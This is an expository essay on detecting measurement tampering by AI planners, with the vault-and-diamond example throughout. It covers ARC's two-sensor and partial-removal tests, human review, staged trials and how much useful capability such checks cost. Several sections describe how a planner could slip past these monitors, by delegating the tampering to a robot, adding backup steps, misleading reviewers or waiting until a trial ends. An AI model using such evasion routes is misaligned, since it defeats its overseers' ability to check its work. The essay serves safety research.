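If a detector scores 0.55 at telling tampering from new good plans, a better detector might score much higher, or the predictor's computation may contain nothing that any efficient method could use to separate the two. Roger and colleagues offer a partial way to find out. They train a classifier on the true labels, which the detectors never receive, and use its performance as a ceiling. If the classifier can separate the two groups, the predictor's computation does contain a difference between them. If it can't, the difference may still exist but be hard to learn.

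The Fermat test for primes illustrates this, because Carmichael numbers such as 561 pass it without being prime. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. Rabin–Miller, a stronger test, keeps halving the exponent. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, and if 561 were prime it would leave 1 or 560. The stronger test takes very little extra work to run, so the difficulty lies in finding it.

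ARC hoped to find a short recipe for turning the weaker test into a stronger one, perhaps by marking parts of it and making them random. If the recipe took fewer parameters to describe than the Fermat test, learning the stronger test might not be much harder than learning the weaker one. The recipe's short length would only be suggestive evidence, because training can find one test more easily than another for other reasons.

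Carmichael numbers also show why the tampering plans in a three-group test shouldn't be a random sample. Below 100 million there are about 5.8 million primes and only 255 Carmichael numbers. Someone who checked a few thousand random numbers that passed the Fermat test would probably conclude that it never fails. A deliberate search can still find the exceptions, so the tampering plans should come from a planner that searches against the predictor as hard as the real planner will.

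Whether such cases are a real obstacle depends on the conjecture that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. Christiano knew of no function that could reach the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known method could efficiently tell apart. He didn't consider this strong evidence for the conjecture, because counterexamples are hard to recognise without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". The conjecture would also have to hold for every possible circuit, with consequences from number theory to neural networks, and he had never seen a claim quite like it. Some calculations already depend on a hidden structure without revealing it. For instance, computing a determinant can show that a group of people can all be paired off without showing who goes with whom. Because of these doubts, he put the conjecture's chance of being true at only about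 20%.

If the conjecture is false, ARC sees a possible fallback that relies on tampering requiring deliberate effort. If random actions can't fool the sensors, a system has to try to tamper, and perhaps any system that can try must also be able to recognise tampering.

If it is true, the false rejections remain, because distinguishing a trap from tampering doesn't make the trap familiar. The owner would still need other evidence that the trap is good.

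## Approving a new mechanism through agreement between sensors

To find out whether a new trap is good, an owner can look at why the sensors agree. If the trap works, the camera and the scale both show a diamond because the diamond is there. If the plan only fakes the readings, it has to fake each one. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main proposal for approving honest new defences relies on this difference. Christiano sketched it in the appendix to his 2022 post for ARC, and Xu quantified it in his interview with Filan.

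### How the two-sensor test works

Xu's vault has a camera and a scale. The diamond is there in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reads "diamond" about half the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would read "diamond" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. Both actually do in 50% of cases, because the diamond causes both readings.

The covariance of the two sensors measures this extra agreement, and here it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If we code the diamond's presence as 1 and its absence as 0, the variance is also 0.25. So variation in whether the diamond is there accounts for all of the extra agreement. Christiano's sketch includes this connection from the variance of "the diamond is safe" to the covariance of the sensors.

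The trusted cases in earlier examples all showed a diamond, but this test also needs cases without one. If the diamond were always there, both sensors would always read "diamond", and two unrelated sensors stuck on "diamond" would agree just as often.

Sensors also make mistakes. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor wrongly reads "diamond" once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other. Both will be wrong in one in a million such cases. An explanation that leaves out these joint errors still accounts for all but about a millionth of the joint "diamond" readings. In Xu's example, an explanation may leave out 0.1% of the trusted behaviour (a tolerance of 0.001), a thousand times as much.

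Now take a new plan for which the predictor forecasts that both sensors will read "diamond". The test looks for a set of mechanisms that meets three conditions:

1. It accounts for at least 99.9% of the trusted behaviour, which here means the joint "diamond" readings.
2. It explains why the camera reads "diamond" under the new plan and, separately, why the scale does.
3. It doesn't imply that both read "diamond" together.

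If such a set exists, the test rejects the plan.

The last two conditions seem to contradict each other. Filan wondered whether he had misheard, and Xu agreed that the idea "sounds absurd". But ARC's heuristic arguments treat events as unrelated until someone points out a connection, so an explanation can include a fault that switches on the camera and a fault that switches on the scale while leaving out the further step that combines them.

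Suppose a robber comes for the first time and the AI system builds a wall. Any set that explains either the camera's reading or the scale's reading has to include the wall, because without it the diamond would be gone. The set must also include the connection from the diamond to both sensors, since nearly all the joint readings in the trusted cases depend on it. The joint reading then follows, because the wall keeps the diamond in place and the diamond sets off both sensors together. No set meets all three conditions, so the wall passes.

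If the system instead fakes each reading, a set can include both fakes and so explain each sensor's reading. The set can leave out the step that combines the fakes, because that step hardly matters in the trusted cases. The joint reading then doesn't follow from the set, so the test rejects the plan.

The wall passes only because of the second condition. Under the basic rule, an explanation could leave out a new defence without penalty, so the wall would have failed.

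With the wall, the common cause of the two readings is the diamond. But if one robber tampers with both sensors, the common cause is the robber, so having a common cause can't be enough to pass. Christiano's sketch handles this by excluding the connection from the robber to the sensors' agreement, since that connection isn't needed for the trusted cases.

This goes wrong if explaining the trusted cases requires such a connection. Suppose power cuts sometimes freeze both sensors on "diamond" and produce 1% of the joint readings in the trusted cases. Every adequate explanation of those readings must then include power cuts as a cause of agreement, so a plan that cuts the power and lets the robber take the diamond would pass. The owner should therefore choose sensors that rarely fail together.

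### Five levers

Xu gave Filan a small example in which a robber is on the way. This has never happened in the trusted cases. The predictor takes in the positions of five levers, all initially off. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth switches on the first sensor and the fifth switches on the second, whether or not there is a diamond. Each lever costs $1 to pull.

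The table shows the cheapest plan that each check would accept, if the planner wants both sensors to read "diamond".

| Check | Levers pulled | Cost | What happens to the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 4 and 5 | $2 | The robber takes it, but both sensors still show it |
| Basic familiar-mechanism check | None | $0 | The robber takes it, because the check blocks every plan that could help |
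| Two-sensor test | 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | It stays in the vault |

The basic check catches the tampering but also rejects the wall, because both are new, so the owner is left without a defence. The two-sensor test approves the wall, which protects the owner for $1 more than the tampering would have cost.

Tampering would be a problem even if using the levers carried no penalty. The levers have 32 settings, and 11 of these make both sensors read "diamond". Only four of the 11 include the complete wall, so a planner that picked among the 11 at random would lose the diamond about 64% of the time.

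The test would also reject the $5 plan that pulls all five levers, although the diamond would be safe. Levers 4 and 5 each explain one of the two readings, so the readings can be explained without the wall. The owner loses nothing from this false rejection, because the $3 plan is still available. Xu didn't think it mattered whether a plan that built the wall also pulled levers 4 and 5.

Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center suggests simulated worlds in which researchers could try to draw the same distinction. One is the Game of Life, where gliders move diagonally across a grid. Two sensors sit on a diagonal, 50 cells apart in each direction, and each detects whether its cell is alive. In the training examples, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because one glider has travelled between them. Two separate gliders with the right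 timing would produce the same readings. A successful method would reject the pair but approve a plan that clears debris off the diagonal and then sends a single glider along it. Clearing debris may be new, but the glider still links the sensors in the usual way.

Another of these worlds more closely resembles the vault. A robot can push rocks and a diamond around before a robber wakes up, while two cameras record colours and a pressure plate measures weight. The method should select plans that trap the robber rather than plans that push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and a diamond-weight object onto the plate. Christiano expected researchers to solve these small problems fairly easily by training a classifier directly. He thought solving them by comparing mechanisms would be harder, but more likely to carry over to difficult cases.

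### Removing part of a plan

Matolcsi describes a later version of ARC's idea, which relies on half-finished tampering tending to make the sensors disagree. The owner removes some of a plan's steps and has the predictor forecast the sensor readings again. If the plan was a real defence, the robber may now succeed, but the camera and the scale will both show that the diamond is gone. If the plan was to tamper with the sensors, one may still give a false reading while the other gives a true one. The test rejects a plan if the predictor forecasts that the sensors would disagree under any subset of its steps.

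With Xu's levers, the wall plan has three steps, which can be kept or removed in eight combinations. Both sensors show "diamond" when all three steps are kept and "no diamond" in the other seven combinations. The tampering plan has two steps, which give four combinations. In two of them, only one sensor shows "diamond", so the test rejects the plan.

This version doesn't compare the plan with trusted cases, so the wall can't fail the check just because it is new. That is its main attraction for an owner worried about lost capability. The lack of comparison also makes the method look separate from the rest of ARC's programme. Matolcsi thought ARC had added it after realising that the original check would struggle in new situations, though he said he might have misunderstood the proposal.

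Roger and colleagues start from the similar observation that if an AI system hacks one of two cameras, the footage won't match, and if it hacks both poorly, the footage may look fake. A single yes-or-no sensor can't reveal tampering this way, but a single video camera might, because the parts of a video have to be consistent with each other.

They turned the observation into a method for their vaults made of code. They train a small classifier on the internal activity of a model that predicts the measurements. The classifier learns to distinguish untrusted programs whose measurements disagree from programs known to be free of tampering. They hope it will then recognise signs of tampering in programs whose measurements all look good. It reached an AUROC of 0.93.

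Roger and colleagues set no threshold in their main results. In an appendix, they chose one using only the distribution of scores, aiming to let through 5% of the tampered programs, and it let through 3.8%. They don't report how many honest programs it would have blocked.

Another of their methods, exclusion fine-tuning, is closer to the two-sensor test. A model is trained on all the data to predict each measurement. It is also trained to predict whether all the measurements will look good, but on data that excludes the untrusted cases in which they all did. This is meant to make the model associate the combined reading with the diamond and not with separate acts of tampering. The method scored 0.89 on the code vaults. However, a simpler version without the training on individual measurements scored 0.90, so the method probably didn't succeed for the intended reason. On a second dataset,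 of stories about AI systems with profit targets, exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly and the classifier trained on disagreements did best.

An owner may also run short of disagreements between sensors to train on, because a planner rewarded for good-looking readings will learn to avoid visible inconsistencies. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the planner to tamper carelessly in a safer environment.

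### How tampering might still pass

A 50-step plan has about a million billion possible selections of steps, far too many to try. If the owner misses the selection that would make the sensors disagree, the tampering passes the test. An incomplete search can't cause false rejections, because the test rejects a plan only when the owner finds a disagreement. The two-sensor test has the same search problem, but with sets of mechanisms instead of selections of steps. Matolcsi wasn't very worried about this objection, because he expected some efficient search would probably work.

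A simple case supports him. Suppose that faking each of two cameras takes ten steps, all of them essential. If the owner keeps each step with a 50% chance, only about one selection in 500 will leave exactly one camera faked. But removing any single step spoils one fake and leaves the other working, so the owner finds the disagreement on the first try. A planner could defeat this shortcut by adding a backup for every step, and one that searches for plans that pass might well do so. Roger and colleagues didn't test their methods against anything trying to evade them.

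Delegation is a more serious problem. Suppose Xu's example had a sixth lever, also costing $1, that starts a robot which pulls levers 4 and 5. The plan would then have only one step, pulling the sixth lever. If the owner keeps that step, both sensors read "diamond", and if the owner removes it, both read "no diamond". The sensors never disagree, so the plan passes. It is also the cheapest plan, so the planner will choose it. Hiring a person to tamper with both sensors would work in the same way.

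ARC's reply is to remove parts of the explanation for the readings instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include one mechanism by which the robot fakes the camera reading and another by which it fakes the scale reading, and removing either would make the readings disagree. In *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi recalls giving this answer to friends who asked about a robot that tampers with the cameras. He told them ARC wanted explanations that would carry over through delegated actions, but when they asked what this meant, he couldn't say, even though he had spent 15 months at ARC.

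The two-sensor test already works with mechanisms, so it should in principle reject the robot, because the robot is not the common cause of the two readings that the trusted cases rely on. The test can do this only if the explanation traces what the robot does to each sensor.

In Filan's objection to Xu, the AI system is good at getting what it wants, and it wants both sensors to read "diamond". That seems to explain both readings without assuming two separate acts of tampering. If the same explanation also covers the trusted cases, the agreement between the sensors looks familiar and the tampering is approved.

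Xu replied that mechanisms have to be more detailed than this. Wanting a result doesn't guarantee that a particular action will produce it, and this action still has to manipulate the first sensor and then the second. He found the matter confusing and wasn't sure his answer was accurate. He thought it would be simpler to ignore the system's aims and consider only a predictor of what an action will do.

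Searching over all sets of mechanisms gives some further protection. An explanation can leave out the system's goal as long as the diamond itself accounts for 99.9% of the joint readings in the trusted cases. This protection would be lost if the predictor also took the shortcut in the trusted cases, forecasting good readings simply because a competent system is trying to produce them. Every adequate explanation would then have to include the shortcut.

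It would be hard to ban such explanations. Matolcsi points out that he expects to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even though he doesn't know who delivers it or how. A predictor will often have to reason about people and other AI systems in the same way. ARC usually answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much as the AI system itself knows, but Matolcsi never understood how to put this into practice.

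### How honest plans might still fail

The best-known source of false rejections is an opponent who attacks the sensors as well as the diamond. Suppose a robber plans to take the diamond and fake the camera and scale readings to hide the theft. The AI system locks the vault and guards both sensors. Without the lock and the guard on the camera, the robber would take the diamond and fake the picture but couldn't reach the scale, so the sensors would disagree. The test therefore rejects the plan, even though the system was protecting the diamond and both sensors.

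According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this as a weak spot and has no solution. Roger and colleagues concede the same limitation. In both the honest case and the tampering case, somebody's attempt to tamper could plausibly have left evidence, so the possibility of evidence doesn't distinguish the two cases. Roger and colleagues also say that tampering by outsiders won't matter in most situations where people oversee an AI system. That is reasonable for a system that writes software inside a company, but less so for one that defends a network against hackers, who routinely try to hide their actions.

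The two-sensor test might reject the same plan. An explanation could include the robber's attempts to fake each reading but leave out the guards who stopped them. It would then account for both sensors without the diamond, and the joint reading wouldn't follow. This depends on whether the rules let an explanation include a cause but leave out whatever blocked it, which ARC hasn't settled.

Removing steps can make the sensors disagree even when nobody has attacked them. For example, the AI system might fill the vault with fog to confuse the robber, then clear it so that the camera can see again. Without the last step, the scale reads "diamond" and the camera shows only fog. If a plan locks the door and changes the scale's battery, removing the battery change could also make the sensors disagree. The two-sensor test should accept both plans, because any explanation of the camera's or the scale's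 reading has to include the step that keeps that sensor working. As before, the diamond then accounts for the agreement.

The two tests also give different results for mixed plans. Suppose the system builds the wall in Xu's example and also pulls lever 4, at a total cost of $4. Only the wall can explain why the second sensor is on, so the two-sensor test counts the diamond as safe and accepts the plan. The partial-removal test rejects the plan because lever 4 alone switches on only one sensor. An owner might welcome that rejection because it discourages needless tampering, but the plan would have kept the diamond safe.

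A larger problem is that honest work can partly succeed. If someone deletes half the lines of a correct program, the rest may pass some tests and fail others. Roger and colleagues don't count disagreement between tests as strong evidence of tampering in their programming dataset, because an innocent mistake can cause it. Applied to code, the partial-removal test might reject a large share of honest plans. The test works better for a diamond in a vault, because the diamond is either there or not, and an honest failure changes every sensor in the same direction.

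The owner could choose a different kind of disagreement, such as one log recording a pass and another a failure for the same test on the same code. A half-written program shouldn't cause that, but forging one of the logs might. Someone would have to find suitable pairs of measurements for each kind of work.

### Removing part of an explanation

Several of these replies depend on removing part of an explanation, which nobody knows how to do in general. Removing part of a plan is easier. If the plan is in English, the owner can delete some of its sentences and run the predictor again. If the plan is in a code people can't read, the owner can still delete pieces at random or add noise to the AI system's internal activity, and see whether signs of tampering appear. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising, but he doesn't see what they have to do with ARC's theory of explanations.

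Matolcsi illustrates the difficulty with gravity. An honest defence of the diamond works partly because gravity stays constant, so that fact belongs in the explanation. He had no idea whether deleting that fact would make the forecast incoherent. It could, because without gravity the camera might still show a diamond while the scale read zero. If that counted as a disagreement, the test would reject every honest plan in a vault with a scale.

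The two-sensor test handles this case because a set of mechanisms has to explain each sensor's reading under the new plan, and no set can explain the scale's reading without gravity. The partial-removal test has no such requirement, so its designers would need another way to decide which parts of an explanation they may delete. Honest plans will fail if the designers protect too few parts, but tampering will pass if the protected parts include the robot's ability to fake both sensors.

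Matolcsi recalls that Christiano and Xu always gave him answers that sounded convincing at the time but that he could never reproduce afterwards. A colleague who replied thought his objections concerned finer points that need more detailed argument. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

Christiano wrote in 2022 that the two-sensor idea depended on how explanations would work, and that ARC had mostly set the idea aside until that was clear. He thought the idea looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, which tracks averages, variances and covariances from one layer of a network to the next. Such a calculation naturally includes the connection between the diamond's variance and the sensors' covariance.

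The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made progress with these calculations. In his 2026 account for ARC, Winer reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights more efficiently than running the network on many random inputs. But a predictor that has learned about diamonds and robbers doesn't have random weights. Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying learned structure and using it to improve such an estimate.

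In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for trained models and using the explanations to predict the models' behaviour. A working two-sensor test would need such explanations, along with rules for which parts an explanation may leave out.

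## Approving a new mechanism by review and retraining

Until something like the two-sensor test works, a simpler option is to treat each rejection as a pause while people look at the plan. Xu outlined this procedure to Filan and called it naive:

1. List the mechanisms that occur in the trusted cases.
2. Flag any plan that relies on a mechanism missing from the list, and put it on hold.
3. Have people inspect the plan.
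4. If the mechanism proves harmless, add it to the list. If it proves harmful, retrain the AI system so that it stops producing such plans.
5. Carry on with the updated list.

The first plan to trap a thief would trigger the check. If the owner then found that the trap held thieves and added it to the list, later traps would pass, so the false rejection would delay one trap rather than block all of them.

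Retraining the AI system changes the computation that the check examines, so the owner would have to explain the trusted cases again for the new network before relying on the list. Penalising every flagged plan could also teach the planner to find tampering that looks familiar, so it seems safer to penalise only plans that people have confirmed as bad.

### When a pause is enough

Xu thought the procedure might be acceptable in a world that doesn't change too fast, where the AI system mostly does normal things and people can take their time over the exceptions. The owner must be able to tolerate the delay, and the reviewers must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

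These conditions are easiest to meet when the aim is to catch a system that turns against its overseers. Christiano thinks flagging every new situation may be acceptable for this purpose. A false alarm leads only to a period of supervision. If the check flags a real betrayal, the overseers shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano writes that this isn't enough if the shutdown itself causes a catastrophe or if people can't supervise the flagged case properly.

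A vault owner faces both problems during a robbery. The thief won't wait for a review, and the plan may be too complicated to follow. A flag shows only that something in the plan is new, not what it is, and a reviewer has to understand something about a mechanism to approve it. A reviewer who can only watch the forecast video is no better able to judge the plan than the people whose ratings led the planner to put a screen in front of the camera.

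The reviewers' task may be easier than judging the whole plan. ARC suggests that people and friendly AI systems could decide only whether a given record of actions and observations might be the result of tampering. They could apply a very cautious standard and look closely for plans that have another agent do the tampering. But the more cautious the standard, the more good plans they will reject.

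### Adding a sixth camera

Sensor upgrades are a good test of the procedure because they change what the check relies on. The AI system will use Xu's sixth camera only once it has trusted cases that include that camera. To collect them, the owner installs the new camera without changing the other five, and records what it shows whenever the old cameras show that people are alive. The owner then explains the trusted cases again using all six cameras. Xu told Filan that this should work, though he hadn't thought it through and mostly considered it outside the scope of his research.

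The owner can check a new camera against the old ones only where the old ones can see. If the sixth camera is infrared, this works by day but not in the dark, which is when the owner needs it. Somebody would have to walk round with a torch to check its night pictures.

Filan's summary was that some sensors should always stay unchanged during an upgrade. An owner could replace all five original cameras by repeating the process. Cameras 1 to 5 would check camera 6, cameras 2 to 6 would check camera 7, and so on. If each replacement had a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the other cameras couldn't reveal, the chance of at least one such fault after 50 replacements would be about 40%. ARC warns that improving sensors step by step can produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. A long run of successful upgrades is therefore only weak evidence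 that the next one is safe.

Xu worried most about upgrading all the cameras at once. People might no longer know how their cameras worked, and they would have no old readings to check the new ones against. An owner can avoid this by running the old and new cameras side by side for a while. That is harder if the change is to something all the sensors share, such as their software.

The people who read the sensors can change too. Suppose an AI system offers Filan's two camera watchers a drug that improves concentration. The owner could give it to one of them and compare their reports on footage where the truth is known. But the drug might make people not only better at spotting thefts but also more inclined to trust the AI system. Footage of ordinary thefts would reveal only the improvement, so the test should also include faulty plans from the AI system. If all the reviewers use the same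 AI assistant, the owner has no unaffected reviewer to compare them with.

### How well reviewers judge unfamiliar work

Nobody has measured how well people judge plans that a familiar-mechanism check has flagged. The nearest evidence comes from research proposals, which people often have to approve before anyone knows whether they will work.

For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They asked 12 AI models whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis, and compared the answers with soundness scores from the conference's reviewers. With ordinary instructions, the models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When the researchers told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only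 20% of the unsound proposals, but their approval of sound ones fell to 36%. Under these strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the unsound ones.

The conference's reviewers had seen the results, so their scores are an imperfect guide to what anyone could have known beforehand. But experts also judged 327 of the proposals without results, and the models still approved 65% of those the experts considered unsound under ordinary instructions. Stricter instructions, much like a higher tolerance in the check, mostly replaced wrong approvals with false rejections.

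Human experts may not do much better when they have little time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked panels of five experts to pick the research idea that had performed better in each of 45 difficult pairs. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, not much more than the roughly 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

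A model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 past comparisons was right on 64.4% of the same pairs, and on 77% of a larger set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that similar training raised a small model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%. These results are encouraging for work with a long record of outcomes, but a new mechanism may have no such record. These models also forecast which idea will get the better measured result. The vault's predictor can already forecast measurements, but the reviewer needs to know whether a good measurement would be accurate.

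*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. It estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%. Letting the researchers discuss their disagreements, and keeping only judgements they felt strongly confident about, raised agreement from 53% to 68%. An owner could likewise have reviewers discuss plans with each other and put uncertain ones on hold. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

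Reviewing plans could be easier than judging these research proposals, because predicting whether a trap will hold a thief is simpler than predicting which research idea will turn out best. It could also be harder, because a planner that searches for plans people approve might select ones that mislead reviewers, whereas nobody selected these proposals for their ability to mislead.

### What review costs

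The effort that review takes depends first on how many plans the check flags and how long each one takes to review. In the earlier invented example, the detector flagged 188 of 10,000 plans: 99 good plans with familiar mechanisms, 80 good plans with new ones, and nine that tampered with the sensors. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 plans every day.

The research studies give some idea of the time per flag. Wen and colleagues' figure was nine minutes. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one research idea, which took 103 hours on average, and other experts then spent about 53 minutes reviewing each finished project. The table shows how many people working eight hours a day would be needed to keep up with 188 flags.

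| Kind of inspection | Time per flag | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement, as in Wen and colleagues | 9 minutes | 4 |
| Fuller review, as in Si and colleagues | 53 minutes | 21 |
| Carrying out the idea, as in Si and colleagues | 103 hours | About 2,400 |

Even a small shortage of reviewers causes long delays. If 188 plans were flagged each day, twenty people who each reviewed nine a day would fall behind by eight plans a day. After 100 days, a newly flagged plan would wait more than four days for review.

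The number of flags falls over time only if the same mechanisms recur. If the 80 new good plans each day rely on the same 20 mechanisms, reviewers could approve nearly all of those mechanisms within a few days. But if every plan uses a mechanism nobody has seen before, the review workload never falls. The number of flags on familiar plans depends on how strict the check is.

Wrong decisions may matter more than the time reviewers spend. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the reviewers make mistakes at the average rates in Ho and colleagues' study. With ordinary instructions, they would approve about 164 of the 179 good plans on hold and 6.7 of the nine tampering plans. With strict instructions, they would approve about 65 good plans and 1.8 tampering plans.

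Let *v* be the value of a good plan and *c* the harm from an approved tampering plan. Leaving out wages, the lenient reviewers produce a net value of 164*v* − 6.7*c* a day, and the strict ones 65*v* − 1.8*c*. The strict reviewers do better once *c* is more than about 20 times *v*. Once *c* is more than about 36 times *v*, even the strict reviewers do more harm than good, and the owner would do better to approve nothing.

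Waiting makes this worse. If good plans lose half their value while on hold, those limits fall to about 10 and 18 times a plan's original value. Some plans lose all their value, such as a defence against a robbery already under way that isn't approved until the next day.

Requiring several approvals would help if reviewers made independent mistakes. Ten lenient reviewers who all had to agree would approve about 43% of the good plans and 5% of the tampering plans, which is better than one strict reviewer on both counts. But people who read the same description and watch the same forecast will often miss the same flaw. The owner would also have to pay for up to ten reviews of every plan.

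### When a bad plan joins the trusted cases

These figures count each wrong approval once, but Xu's procedure adds the bad plan's mechanism to the list, and the check then accepts other plans that work the same way. A planner that searches for good-looking forecasts will tend to return to a reliable form of tampering once the check permits it. If it uses that mechanism in five plans a day and people take 60 days to notice, one mistake leads to 300 tampering plans.

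Even careful reviewers will probably approve a bad mechanism eventually. If each mechanism they approve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of the first 1,000 is bad is about 63%.

The harm from a single wrong approval depends on the tolerance. One entry on Xu's list is enough to make a mechanism familiar, but Christiano's rule requires more. With a million trusted cases and ε = 0.001, one approved trap accounts for only about a millionth of the good outcomes, so the check would still reject the next trap. The reviewers would have to approve just over 1,000 traps before the check treated them as familiar. This limits the harm from one mistake, but it also means the reviewers have to approve the same good idea repeatedly. A designer could reduce that work by giving approved cases extra weight, but this would also increase the effect of wrong approvals.

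The owner can also record which approval let each plan through. If the owner later discovers that a mechanism is bad, they can remove it from the list and review everything that depended on it. That may not undo all the damage. If a plan permanently altered a camera, every trusted case collected with that camera since then is also in doubt.

### Limited trials

When reviewers can't judge a plan from its description, they can try it on a small scale. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts' average rating of the effectiveness of an AI system's ideas fell from an expected 6.0 out of 10 to 4.1 after the ideas were carried out. Ideas written by people scored 4.8 both before and after. The final difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, but the AI system's ideas had clearly lost more. The system was an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than today's,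 so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems.

A trial helps only if it measures something that the forecast didn't cover. If the owner tries a tampering plan in one vault and reads the usual sensors, the sensors will show a diamond, just as the predictor forecast. Somebody needs to open the vault and have a jeweller examine the stone. Doing this for every plan would be too expensive, but a small trial can include it.

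After 100 harmless trials, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and that limit holds only if later uses resemble the trials. An AI system may behave differently once the trials are over. In his account for the Alignment Research Center, Winer warns against assuming that a model's average error is low because its error was low on 100 random inputs. Training has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, he argues, and quite possibly to fool them. Filan imagines a system that waits until day 50 to misbehave, which a 40-day trial would miss. A 60-day trial would catch that system, but not one that waits for the trial to end.

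Some harms appear late even without deception. If a trap has a 1 in 200 chance each day of injuring a guard, a 30-day trial in one vault has about a 14% chance of revealing the problem. Running the trial in ten vaults at once raises this to about 78%. But if the trap's spring always fails after 200 days, a 30-day trial will miss the failure no matter how many vaults it covers.

Other harms appear only at scale. A trap that works well in one vault because thieves don't expect it may become useless once 10,000 vaults have one and thieves have learned to avoid it. An AI system that controls all of those vaults might also have an opportunity to seize power that it may not have had with only one.

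The owner can expand in stages, perhaps from one vault to ten and then to 1,000, with independent inspections at each stage and the old defences still in place elsewhere. If a bad mechanism gets through, this limits the damage it does before anyone has to decide whether to trust it everywhere. However, each stage delays the benefits of a good plan and reveals only the harms that occur at that size. Some plans can't be tried in stages. For example, people could test the parts of a meteor shield, but they couldn't fully test the shield until a meteor came.

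## Estimating what is still lost across a whole workload

An owner who reviews unfamiliar plans and tries out the promising ones will still lose some good plans and get others too late. Counting those plans doesn't show how much the owner has lost, because rejecting a clever trap hardly matters if an ordinary lock would have done nearly as well. The owner has to work out the loss on each task and add up the results. For a single task:

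loss = value of the best good plan − value of the best good plan that wins approval

A plan's value is its actual worth minus its costs and any harm it does. If no plan is approved, the second term is the value of doing nothing. A tampering plan is never good, however high its forecast, so blocking one adds nothing to the loss. Approving one does harm, but that harm is separate from this loss.

If the diamond in Xu's five-lever example is worth $100, the best good plan is the $3 wall, which leaves the owner with $97. The basic familiar-mechanism check blocks the wall and the robber takes the diamond, so the loss is $97. The two-sensor test approves the wall, so the loss is zero, even though it also rejects the $5 plan that pulls every lever.

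### A hundred tasks

Suppose an AI system has 100 tasks, each worth one unit if it follows the best plan. In 90 of them, the best plan is familiar. In six, the best plan is unfamiliar, but a familiar plan would achieve 80% as much. In the other four, the best plan is unfamiliar and no familiar plan works.

| Number of tasks | Best good plan | Value of the best approved plan | Loss per task | Total loss |
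|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Familiar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | New, with a familiar substitute | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | New, with no substitute | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | | | | 5.2 |

The check rejects the best plan in 10% of the tasks, but the owner loses only 5.2% of the value. Most of that loss comes from the four tasks with no substitute. If reviewers approve the new plans for two of those four in time, the loss falls to 3.2 units.

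Suppose that the four tasks are emergencies worth ten units each, and that no review finishes in time. The whole workload is then worth 136 units and the loss is 41.2, or about 30%. The system does the same work as before, worth 94.8 units, and the check makes the same decisions, so only the value of the blocked work has changed.

So a designer can't conclude that little capability is lost just because benign novel plans are rare. It also seems likely that high-stakes situations often call for novel plans. If a familiar plan would stop a certain kind of robbery, the owner has probably dealt with that kind already, so the robberies that turn into emergencies will tend to be ones nobody has a ready answer for.

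The tasks may also depend on each other. Suppose a project needs all ten of its tasks to succeed, and each has a 4% chance of having no familiar solution. The chance that at least one blocks the project is about 34%. A company designing a new drug might be in this position, because a good way to make the drug is worth little without a good way to deliver it.

These figures are invented, and Matolcsi and his former colleagues disagreed about how many tasks would need a new plan. A detector that wrongly flags some familiar plans would also add to the loss, though usually not by much.

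### Why the loss is hard to measure

An owner who estimates the loss from a small random sample of tasks can miss the tasks that account for it. If 4% of tasks have no familiar solution, a random sample of 50 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. If one task in 1,000 is a disaster that only an unfamiliar plan could prevent, a random sample of 100 will include no such task about 90% of the time. It would be better to group the tasks by what is at stake and examine more of the high-stakes ones.

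Even for a task in the sample, the owner has to know the value of the best good plan, including plans nobody has thought of. *Eurasia Review* discusses a similar difficulty in route planning.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) uses the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found one with a length of 855,597 units. Checking that it visited every place was easy, but nobody knew whether a shorter one existed. By June, researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01%, too long. In May 2004 they proved that it was the shortest. The whole calculation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

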